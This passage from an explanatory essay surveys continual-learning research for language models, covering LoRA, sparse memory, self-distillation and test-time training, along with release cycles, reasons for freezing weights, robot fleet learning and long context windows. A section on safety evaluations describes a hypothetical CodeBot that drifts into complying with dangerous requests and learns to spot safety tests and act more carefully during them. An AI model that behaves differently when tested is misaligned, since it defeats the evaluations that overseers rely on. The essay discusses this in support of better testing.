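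In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model fully fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.545 on tests of earlier skills, while one trained on the same code with a rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.613 and 0.616. LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA caused a substantial loss of earlier skill, and adding a penalty on harmful changes recovered about 4 percentage points.

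B × A changes the table for every input that passes through it, so training only a small set of numbers doesn't confine the damage. For example, a correction about one metal can change answers about French history.

### Choosing which memories to change

Lin and colleagues tried to keep new training from damaging old skills by changing only weights that other topics rarely use. They replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches of the memory and uses only 32 slots from each.

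Changing every slot that a new fact touches still caused forgetting, since some slots help with grammar or other general purposes. The program therefore scores each slot on how much the new text uses it and how rarely ordinary text does:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the new lookups but appears in all 1,000 reference batches. Its score is zero because the logarithm is zero. Another slot accounts for 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine reference batches. Its score is 0.001 × ln(1,001 / 10), or about 0.0046, so it ranks higher. The program updates only the top 500 slots and freezes everything else.

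Models then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases, and were tested on separate general-knowledge questions. Full fine-tuning cut the score on those questions by 89% and LoRA cut it by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. In a second test, which used 1,824 Wikipedia passages with one update per passage, the sparse method again matched the others on the new material and caused much less forgetting.

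A developer would have to build such a memory into its model, and the models in use may not have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models after pretraining. It reports that a model trained this way learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly damaged its performance on school mathematics problems.

### Learning from the model's own answers

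The choice of training data can matter as much as the choice of weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed answers, with on-policy reinforcement learning. The experiments used a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than fine-tuned models that had reached the same skill on the new task. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of other abilities.

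To find out why, they built a small test in which a network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For an image of an 8, "0", "2" and "8" are all correct. Supervised training has to pick one labelling, which may be far from what the network would have answered anyway. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, so it mostly strengthens correct answers that the network already gives. In this illustration, both training methods raise accuracy from 95% to 98%:

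| Answer to an image of an 8 | Before training | After training to answer "0" | After rewarding any even digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0" | 5% | 96% | 5% |
| "2" | 45% | 1% | 46.5% |
| "8" | 45% | 1% | 46.5% |
| Any odd digit | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Shift from the original | 0 | 3.3 | 0.02 |

The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the old probability times ln(old probability / new probability). In the small test, the KL divergence on the new task alone explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less reliably.

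Reinforcement learning gives no protection against forgetting beyond this. When the researchers worked out the correct labels closest to the network's original answers and used them for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This makes Steinhardt's projection more plausible, because deployed copies constantly produce their own answers, and a developer that updates quickly on them, as Cursor does, gets on-policy data without extra work. But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it can't teach a fact that the model would never guess.

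*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do on-policy training without a reward. The same network acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and an expert's example answer, while the student sees only the question and writes its own response. At every token of that response, the program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's and updates the student towards the teacher. Cursor's inserted reminders work on the same principle.

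The method depends on in-context learning, which provides a good teacher. On a test of choosing software tools, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 42% of problems alone and all of them with an example in its context. With the example, its answers departed from its original behaviour about half as much as those of a model fine-tuned on the examples. Trained on tool use, science and medicine in sequence, the self-distilled model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, while the conventionally fine-tuned model lost each skill after moving on to the next.

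Self-distillation also did well with new facts. The researchers used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on 2025 natural disasters, which the base model had no information about. They asked direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| How the model got the information | Direct questions fully right | Indirect questions right |
|---|---|---|
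| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It works better with larger models, because they learn better from context. It was worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, and the model still lost some earlier ability. The student also sometimes began with "Based on the text" when it had no text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes further failures in reasoning models and links them to the suppression of points where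 the reasoning could branch.

O'Neill's results are less favourable to self-distillation. In the twenty-fact test, on-policy versions of self-distillation retained 27% to 31% of the answers and an off-policy version only 13%, which supports using on-policy data. But simple fine-tuning on varied examples retained 46%. The self-distillation teachers were given only the bare fact, and the model had 4 billion weights, so it may have been too weak a teacher.

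### Safe directions and missing words

Two papers from October 2026 examine the damage inside the weights. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) applies the safe directions from the two-weight example. Each table of weights responds strongly to some patterns of input and weakly to others. Supervised fine-tuning mostly changes how the table handles the strong patterns, while on-policy methods tend not to. Subspace Tuning, the paper's method, restricts every update to the weak patterns and can protect up to 99% of the possible directions. The model still learns the new task well. The benefit grows with model size and the amount of data, and forgetting almost disappears in large models.

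O'Neill's team had less success with a related idea, a penalty meant to keep each new LoRA update away from the directions of earlier updates. Accuracy on questions that required using old facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, a difference too small to be reliable. The updates already overlapped by less than 1% without the penalty, so it had little overlap to remove. Subspace Tuning instead protects the strongest patterns in the model's existing weights.

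*A Deafening Silence* (2026) finds that much of the damage occurs in the numbers the network uses to score tokens that never appear in the new text. Suppose a developer trains an English-speaking model on Korean text. At each position, the update raises the probability of the correct Korean token and lowers the probability of every other token, including all the English ones. Each push on an English token is tiny but always in the same direction. Because the optimizer Adam rescales slopes as AdamW does, a steady slope of one millionth produces about as large a change as a steady slope of one, so the numbers used to score English tokens drift badly after enough updates.

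A one-line change to the optimizer removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights, without harming the new learning. In a Qwen model learning Korean, combining this change with replay removed 80%. The correction has to happen during training, since repairing the affected numbers afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the model had lost. Information may survive in the weights, as O'Neill's forgotten facts did, and still be hard to restore.

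### Weights that change while the model reads

Some researchers avoid permanent damage by changing the weights only for the text being read. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a 3-billion-weight model that keeps training as it reads. It updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens or so to predict that text better, or about 128 times over a 128,000-token document. Earlier training optimizes the starting weights for how well the model predicts after such updates. Only part of the last quarter of the network changes, and a fixed layer beside each changing one preserves older knowledge.

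The model predicts long texts slightly better than a standard one that can look back at every token, and it reads a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast. But it retains the gist and loses details. In a test of finding a pass-key hidden in a text of that length, the standard model succeeded 99% of the time and this one 6%. Training was also 3.4 times slower at the short lengths where most pretraining happens.

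The weight changes apply to only one text, and the model returns to its original weights before the next. Tandon and colleagues regard this personal learning as closer to how people learn than hourly updates to a chatbot that everyone shares. The method leaves the shared model undamaged, but other copies learn nothing from it.

In a standard language model, the memory of the current text changes with every token, and the weights never change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposed a model, Hope, with several layers that update at speeds between these extremes. The fast layers take in new material and soon overwrite it, while the slow ones keep it longer and can help the fast ones recover what they lost.

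To test the idea on existing models, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models learned to sort short texts into as many as 150 categories, introduced in stages, and did better than in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation and a system with a separate learner. In a harder test, models learned two languages they barely knew, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translated from both. A model that relied on ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, translated almost as well as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately. The sequence had only two languages, though, and the researchers didn't test whether what the models learned would last through months of other work.

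### Different changes need different updates

Most of these papers tested a new method on tasks its inventors chose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) ran the same tests on eight methods, using the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions. Four change all the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, and SDPO, which trains on the model's own better and worse answers. Of the last two, one compresses information into a small add-on, and the other, a form of test-time training, adjusts some weights for each input.

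The first test had three unrelated stages: using software tools, answering questions about company accounts, and biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the accounts questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three.

In the second test, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 while keeping the ones that didn't. In the initial results, GRPO did best among the methods that change the weights, while self-distillation appeared to do serious harm, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the supposed changes were only edits to wording or format. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the harm largely vanished. Self-distillation then neither learned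 the new facts nor damaged the old ones, while GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last batch of changed facts, compared with 0.17 without training.

The third test gave the model six years of companies' annual reports in order and asked it to predict from each report whether the company's shares would rise over the next 30 days. The clues are weak and a correct prediction may be luck, so GRPO often reinforced the wrong lesson and performance got worse. Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years. That figure is uncertain, because by the end only one future year remained, with 50 test reports, and the score from random guessing on 50 reports has a standard error of seven points.

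In the last test, agents did chains of tasks in an email program, each depending on the one before. Both a growing file of advice and fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work helped, but success still fell steeply as the chains got longer.

The paper concludes that different kinds of change call for different updates. Its evidence supports that general point better than it supports a ranking of the methods. Each stage had only about 500 examples, or roughly 16 updates for the methods that change all the weights. The paper's version of self-distillation also uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, whereas Shenfeld's teacher is given an example answer. A teacher that has never been given the new fact pulls the student back towards the old one.

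A developer merging a day's experience would face all these kinds of change at once. The model should add a skill when it encounters a new programming language, replace a fact when a country gets a new prime minister, and barely update on a user's lucky guess about a share price. A single averaged gradient doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the developer would have to sort the lessons before merging them.

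### Small models and short sequences

The tests are small compared with what parallel learning would require. The table gives the largest model and the longest sequence tested for each method, but these two figures often come from different experiments.

| Method | Largest model, in weights | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8 billion | 1,824 passages |
| Sparse memory | 1.3 billion | 1,824 passages |
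| On-policy reinforcement learning | 8 billion | Six years of company reports |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | Twenty facts |
| Self-written notes (SEAL) | 8 billion | 200 passages in a single batch |
| Test-time training | 8 billion | One text of 128,000 tokens, or six years of company reports |
| Nested learning | 8 billion | 150 categories |

Even at 512 tokens each, 1,824 passages come to less than a million tokens. The million model copies Steinhardt describes would write that much in about a tenth of a second.

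Size may well help, since Self-distillation and Subspace Tuning both improved as models grew, and the leading models learn from context far better than any model in the table. Parallel learning also has the advantage of variety. These experiments mostly taught one narrow thing at a time, while a million copies would send in code, letters, translations and tax questions together. Skills that people use every day would get constant practice, which is a kind of replay that requires nothing extra.

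Skills that hardly anyone used that day would be most at risk because they would get no practice, yet the model might need them next month. A developer can replay old data for the rare skills it knows about and test each new version before release, as Cursor does for coding. Tests for a general-purpose model have to cover far more than coding, and running them after every update takes time. This is one reason to combine many improvements into a single release.

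## How new skills and modalities reach all copies today

If a developer combines many improvements into one release, none can ship until all are ready. This casts doubt on the fifth premise, that new weights soon reach every copy. Steinhardt based it on how easily a developer can copy weights to every server. He was right that copying is easy. In April 2025, OpenAI took two days to roll out a GPT-4o update to all ChatGPT users and about one day to roll it back. But producing weights that a developer is willing to copy takes much longer than copying them.

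### From a lesson to a release

Suppose a coding agent finds a workaround for a bug in a widely used program. The workaround is available only to that copy of the model, and only until its conversation ends. To put it into the weights, the model's developer first has to find out about the problem from complaints, failed tasks or new text on the web. The developer can then collect examples, or build a practice environment with a copy of the buggy program and tests that pass once an agent gets around the bug.

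OpenAI described the later steps when it explained what went wrong with GPT-4o. Its researchers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the company tests the model on mathematics, coding and chat, has expert staff try it, and runs safety checks. If the model might be among the most capable, staff and outsiders also try to break its safeguards, and the company checks whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A small group of users then tries it in an A/B test before everyone gets it.

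OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Anthropic kept a similar pace in 2026 with Claude Fable, its line of models for the hardest tasks. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's documentation pages *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* and its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A model's knowledge cutoff is the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic gives the same cutoff, June 2026, for all four models in its current line-up.

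| Model | Released | Knowledge cutoff | Days since previous release | Days from end of cutoff month to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | | 129 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 84 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 69 | 132 |

New facts take longer to reach a model than the gaps between releases suggest. An event on 1 July 2026 happened too late to be in the training data for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2. On 5 December, 157 days later, a Fable model would probably still have to look it up. Skills can arrive sooner, because a developer can add practice tasks after it stops collecting text. Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor in coding, reasoning and vision with the same knowledge cutoff, so the improvement probably came from other training rather than newer text.

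A model may learn little from the most recent text in its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, but the company lists the model's knowledge as reliable only up to February 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months, so data collected soon after it contains only a small part of what they will eventually write about it.

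Some releases come much closer together. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) links to reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) add GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A week is hardly enough for the whole cycle, so OpenAI was almost certainly preparing GPT-6.1 Sol before it released GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore can't have learned much from customers' use of GPT-6 Sol.

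A new release doesn't reach every copy, because old versions stay in service. Copies of Fable 5, for example, will learn nothing from Fable 5.2's training. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, and a business that built a product on it may prefer to keep using it.

Cursor needs about five hours per round to update Composer, so it could have completed about 330 rounds in the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. At the rate of one round a day that Steinhardt projected, there would have been 69. Releases every ten weeks allow only about five rounds a year of learning from customers, which is a serious limit when each lesson depends on the one before.

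### What the companies say about live weights

Anthropic says it won't change a live model, and it warns developers not to assume that a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, always points to the newest version. Some of its older models, though, have a second name that points to the latest release.

OpenAI also offers names of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that the company updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, both in ChatGPT and behind the developer name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest". A program that used this name could therefore get different answers from one day to the next without the customer changing anything. The difference would come from OpenAI's new version, not from the model learning from the program's requests.

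Google has published some of the best-known research on models that change their own weights during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, describes two of Google's designs. Titans keeps the main model frozen and attaches a small memory network that updates itself when something surprising happens. The other, Nested Learning, is the work behind the Hope model. Ali Behrouz, its lead author, doubted that it would be enough for continual learning, and Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less. These are research models, and Google sells ordinary fine-tuning to customers who want different weights.

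Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Anthropic hasn't released a shared model that updates its weights as customers use it, which would be one such solution. Text memory might also count, which would make the prediction harder to judge.

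Developers use some customer feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings OpenAI collects, but it doesn't change the model until the next round of training.

The most instructive work is often done for businesses, but that work is harder to use for training. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data from its developer service. When Anthropic began asking consumers in August 2025 whether it could train on their chats, it left business accounts out. Under terms like these, if the coding agent found its fix while working for a company, the developer couldn't train on that conversation without the company's agreement.

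### Why developers freeze the weights

Freezing the weights keeps test results valid after release. If a government institute spends weeks checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its findings apply to the same weights that customers use. If the model kept learning, customers would soon be using a version that nobody had tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. CodeBot can become less safe even if nobody attacks it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those flaws. Users who object to its refusals are mostly honest, so it learns to give in. It may also come to recognise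 the formal style of a safety test and behave more carefully during one.

Daily testing could easily miss a gradual rise in how often CodeBot gives in to dangerous requests. Suppose it refuses 99% of them at launch, and each day's update lowers the figure by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the change from one day to the next is too small to detect. After 90 days, CodeBot refuses only 90%. To catch this, the developer has to compare each version with the one that passed the original tests, not just with yesterday's.

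The Oxford essay proposes a rule of this kind, under which a model must be retested if it drifts too far from its tested state. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned, giving regulators a continuous view of it, and separating the parts that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Separating them would be a big change, because today the same weights serve both purposes, and an update that damages old skills can damage safety training too. Researchers might also inspect the model's internals. If they knew, for example, which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. According to the essay, none of these remedies is ready. More frequent testing also has a drawback, because a model that learns from everything it sees could learn from the tests how to pass them.

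Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before customers get it, which puts it between the two cases the essay mostly contrasts: models that stay fixed for months and models that never stop changing. Software can run Cursor's tests, but a general-purpose model also needs tests where human experts judge the answers, and nobody can do all of that in five hours. Testing time therefore limits how often a careful developer can release a model.

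Late in 2026, safety work seems to have delayed Anthropic's releases more than training did. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). On 5 December, the company published charts showing three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's overall measure of ability. By the time the charts appeared, the August model had existed for more than three months without the public being able to use what it had learned.

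According to the same Chinese article, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. That is less than a hundredth of the operations in the run Steinhardt projected for 2030.

Privacy is another reason to keep the weights fixed. Suppose the London firm's assistant reads a confidential price list on Monday, and the developer trains the shared weights on that conversation overnight. Training makes the model more likely to reproduce the exact wording, so a competitor who asks the right question on Tuesday might get the firm's prices. A model usually retains little from one conversation among millions, but it could retain much more of a document that the firm's staff paste in every day.

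This would be hard to undo. A developer can delete a document from a text memory, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nobody has a reliable way to remove a single lesson from the weights. Forgetting doesn't reliably delete a fact either. In the experiments by O'Neill's team, a model that had stopped answering questions about a fact usually still gave it a raised probability.

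Developers can remove names and figures before training, or limit how much any one conversation can change the weights. But a limit strict enough to keep the model from learning one firm's secret would also keep it from learning about a bug that only one firm had encountered. A million copies are especially well placed to discover rare events, so this protection would remove some of parallel learning's main advantage.

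Finally, shared weights spread mistakes to every copy as quickly as lessons. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B tests looked good, and it planned to try some models on volunteers first. Both changes make a bad update less likely to get through, but they add work to every release.

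### A private variant for each customer

A business that doesn't want to wait can pay for its own version of a model. Transformer gives the example of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building commercial AI products, which lets customers adjust Gemini with LoRA. Customers of such services typically supply example requests with good replies. The service trains a LoRA addition on each customer's examples and uses it only for that customer's requests.

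The addition takes little storage. If a network has 200 tables, each with 131,072 extra numbers as in the earlier rank-16 example, and each number takes two bytes, the file is about 52 megabytes, roughly the size of a short phone video. According to Transformer, the method is good for small adjustments but unsuitable for large changes of skill.

The lessons stay in these private files. If a thousand law firms each tune Gemini to draft contracts, Google has a thousand separate additions, and no firm benefits from another's corrections. Google could try to merge them, but it would need the firms' consent, and each firm would probably lose some of what its version had gained.

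A private variant can also fall behind the shared model. LoRA trains an addition to fit one set of weights, so the addition may make a new version perform worse, and the customer generally has to retrain it. Until then, the customer stays on the old version and gets none of the new one's skills. Fine-tuning by customers therefore creates more versions to update, but parallel learning needs all the copies to have the same weights.

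### New kinds of data

Steinhardt expected the model of 2030 to learn from many kinds of data besides text and pictures, such as molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and brain scans. He thought customers would pay for models that could explain a protein or edit an engineering drawing, and that developers would look for other data as they ran short of text. He noted that telescopes would soon produce exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data a day, and suggested that a model trained on such data might understand stars and genes much better than people do.

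So far, general-purpose models have mostly added the kinds of data that people can see and hear. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as the inputs of all its current models, and text as the output. Google's Gemini models also accept sound and video. A model that takes only text and images can still work with most of Steinhardt's examples if somebody converts them first:

| Data | A form that the model can read |
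|---|---|
| Molecular structures | A line of letters for the atoms and bonds, such as CCO for ethanol |
| Network traffic | A written log |
| Machine code | Written instructions or hexadecimal digits |
| Astronomical images | An ordinary picture, without most of the measured detail |
| Brain scans | A series of flat slices |

Conversion works well for a small molecule but badly for a telescope's raw measurements. Specialist models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, train on scientific data directly, but they aren't general-purpose assistants. Steinhardt's forecast may still come true by 2030, but new kinds of input seem less necessary for scientific ability than he suggested. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and problems of this kind can be solved with mathematics and reasoning in text.

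Parallel learning can't add a kind of input that the network can't read. A language model processes sequences of tokens, so if nothing converts X-rays into tokens, a million copies could discuss X-rays with doctors and still be unable to look at one. Adding a modality requires a change to the network itself and then a new release, although Steinhardt hoped that pooled updates would supply any missing skill.

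A developer can make that change by adding tokens to the vocabulary. Proteins are chains built mainly from 20 amino acids, so 20 new tokens would be enough to write one down. The network represents every token as a list of numbers, and the lists for the new tokens start out random, so they mean nothing until training adjusts them. For pictures, developers usually add an encoder, a second network that turns an image into lists of the same length as those for tokens. The model then needs paired data, such as pictures with captions, to connect the new input with what it has learned from text. Mixing in ordinary text, or freezing some of the old weights, helps preserve its earlier skills.

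Robot movement is a well-documented example. In 2024, Physical Intelligence built π0 by adding movement to a model that already handled text and images. It trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of recorded robot work, equivalent to about five years of full-time work for a person. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model that follows the design of π0.5, π0's successor. It has a language model with 2 billion weights, an image encoder, and a network with 300 million weights that produces the movements.

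*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses π0 on robots with three cameras. The encoder turns each camera's image into a 16-by-16 grid of tokens, so the model receives 768 image tokens along with a written instruction, such as to pack a phone.

The network then has to turn this input into joint movements, which are continuous numbers and not a choice from a vocabulary. It learns to do this by repairing movements that the program has spoiled with random noise:

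mixture = (1 − w) × noise + w × recorded movement

The program picks a weight w between 0 and 1 to mix the noise with the recorded movement, and the network learns to predict the recorded movement minus the noise. If the noise for one joint is −0.4 and the recorded value is 0.6, the mixture at w = 0.5 is 0.1 and the correct prediction is +1.0. On the robot, the model starts with pure noise and takes several small steps in the direction it predicts, until it has a short sequence of movements to carry out.

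### Robots that pool their experience

A million robots could collect 10,000 hours of experience in 36 seconds. Nobody has that many robots to train together, but companies have begun to pool the experience of smaller fleets, much as Steinhardt described. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the robot maker AgiBot, trained one model on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked grocery shelves. The other twelve worked in groups of three to make tea, mix cocktails, make fruit juice and pack shoes, jobs that took three to five minutes each.

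The robots worked for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of experience. They sent each completed attempt to a central computer, which mixed the new data with older recordings, updated the shared model, and sent new weights to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. Only the movement network changed during this stage. Freezing the language and vision parts protected what they had already learned.

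The model received a reward only at the end of a successful attempt. That is very little feedback for several minutes of work, so the researchers also trained a second network to estimate, from the current scene and the planned movement, how well the attempt was likely to turn out. These estimates guided the model at every stage of making the tea. The table shows average scores on the four long tasks, where 1 means the robot completed every step without trouble.

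| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning on stored data | 0.79 |
| The same, plus four hours of pooled experience | 0.91 |

Pooled experience therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over imitation, and better use of old data for the rest. The final model averaged 0.95 across all eight tasks. Some of the new experience came from people, who took over when a robot needed correcting.

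*Learning from Fleet Experience* used no such corrections after an initial stage of human teaching, and used up to 96 robots. All 96 worked on one task, packing a phone, a charger, a cable, a case and a manual into a box. What the fleet learned carried over to two robots that had supplied no training data. On those robots, the model succeeded in 79.2% of 120 attempts before the fleet's learning and 98.3% afterwards.

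The model learned by imitating the fleet's successful attempts, and failures determined which of those it trained on most. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of the robot's observations from shortly before the end and searched for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trained more often on the ten closest matches. With 16 robots, this method reached 86.7%. Training on all successes equally, without the search, reached only 64.2%, which was worse than before the fleet started learning. Pooling experience therefore hurt performance unless the program could select the relevant parts. Developers have the same difficulty with rare lessons when they average updates from a million conversations.

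The size of the fleet mattered too. With eight robots, the model got worse at packing phones and at assembling a stool. Raising the number from 16 to 96 improved phone packing from 86.7% to 98.3%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done as well as 96.

Updating the robots more often didn't always help. Of the three intervals tested with 16 robots, sending out new weights every 500 training steps worked best. Updating every 1,500 steps gave a success rate of 80.0%, but with 120 attempts per test, the difference from the best result could be due to chance. Updating every 100 steps gave 75.0%, a drop less likely to be due to chance. So even when a developer can send new weights to every copy within minutes, the fastest schedule may not be the best.

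In this experiment, people still had to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene for the next one. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so 96 robots working without a break would finish nearly 40 attempts a minute, and a million would finish about 400,000. Resetting is easier for a software agent because a computer can restore files automatically, but something still has to judge whether the agent's work was good.

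## Learning in the context window and through shared notes

A fleet of robots can get new weights within minutes, but customers of a general-purpose model wait about ten weeks. In the meantime, each copy can learn from the text in its context window and leave notes for other copies. Neither method changes the weights, so neither risks catastrophic forgetting.

### What attention does with earlier text

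For each token it reads, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. The better the match, the more of that token's value goes into the next step of the calculation. This operation is called attention, and Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, give the standard formula, in which d is the length of the lists:

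score of a token = (current query · that token's key) / √d

share of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far

output = sum of share × value over all tokens so far

Suppose the London firm's assistant is about to write a date. A token from the clerk's remark about day-first dates has a score of 3, and two other tokens have scores of 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, the token from the remark gets 20.1 / 22.1, or 91%, of the attention and largely determines the format. The remark doesn't change the model's weights, which training has already set so that useful tokens tend to score high.

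With a thousand irrelevant tokens instead of two, the remark's share falls to 2%. To keep its 91% share among a million irrelevant tokens, the remark would need a score of about 16. Real networks run many of these comparisons in parallel and can learn to score relevant tokens far above the rest, but the example shows why relevant information is harder to pick out of a long text.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Whatever a copy has learned in context is in this cache and is lost when the server deletes it, although the server can rebuild the cache from a saved transcript. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues report a size of 84 gigabytes for Meta's Llama 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens. Computation grows faster than memory because every new token must be compared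 with all earlier ones. Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

A chip can also serve fewer users at once when their contexts are long. On a single H100, the smaller Llama 8B produces 77 times fewer tokens per second with 120,000-token contexts than with 1,000-token contexts.

### Windows of a million tokens

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Google's *Long context* lists 1 million or more for many Gemini models. A million tokens of text is about ten times as long as the first Harry Potter book.

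A model may accept a text of that length without using all of it well. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99%, but finding a fact is easier than telling similar passages apart. The MRCR test puts several near-identical requests into a long conversation and has the model reproduce the reply to one of them. According to the technology site OraCore, Google's open Gemma 4 models, released in 2026 with windows of 256,000 tokens, scored between 43% and 66% on MRCR at 128,000 tokens, with the largest model scoring highest. Without scores on short conversations, we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from length.

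Agents can also go wrong long before the window is full. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes how 2025 models running a simulated vending machine business in Vending-Bench sometimes derailed and lost large sums with much of their window unused. In long chats, they could give their own earlier mistakes so much weight that users preferred to start again. Newer models seem to have less trouble with this. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, though such a task presumably runs through several windows connected by summaries or notes.

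### The 15-million-token estimate

Amodei thinks long contexts might substitute for much of on-the-job learning. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that in-context learning is a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of what people do on the job, and that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. He sees lengthening the context window as an engineering problem, in which a developer has to train the model on longer texts and then find the memory to serve them.

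A simple estimate shows how far this could go. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, then

15,000,000 tokens ÷ 30,000 tokens a day = 500 days

That is well over a year of daily work, long enough for most beginners to become competent. The estimate holds only if text captures the work, somebody can afford such a window, and the model can use all of it.

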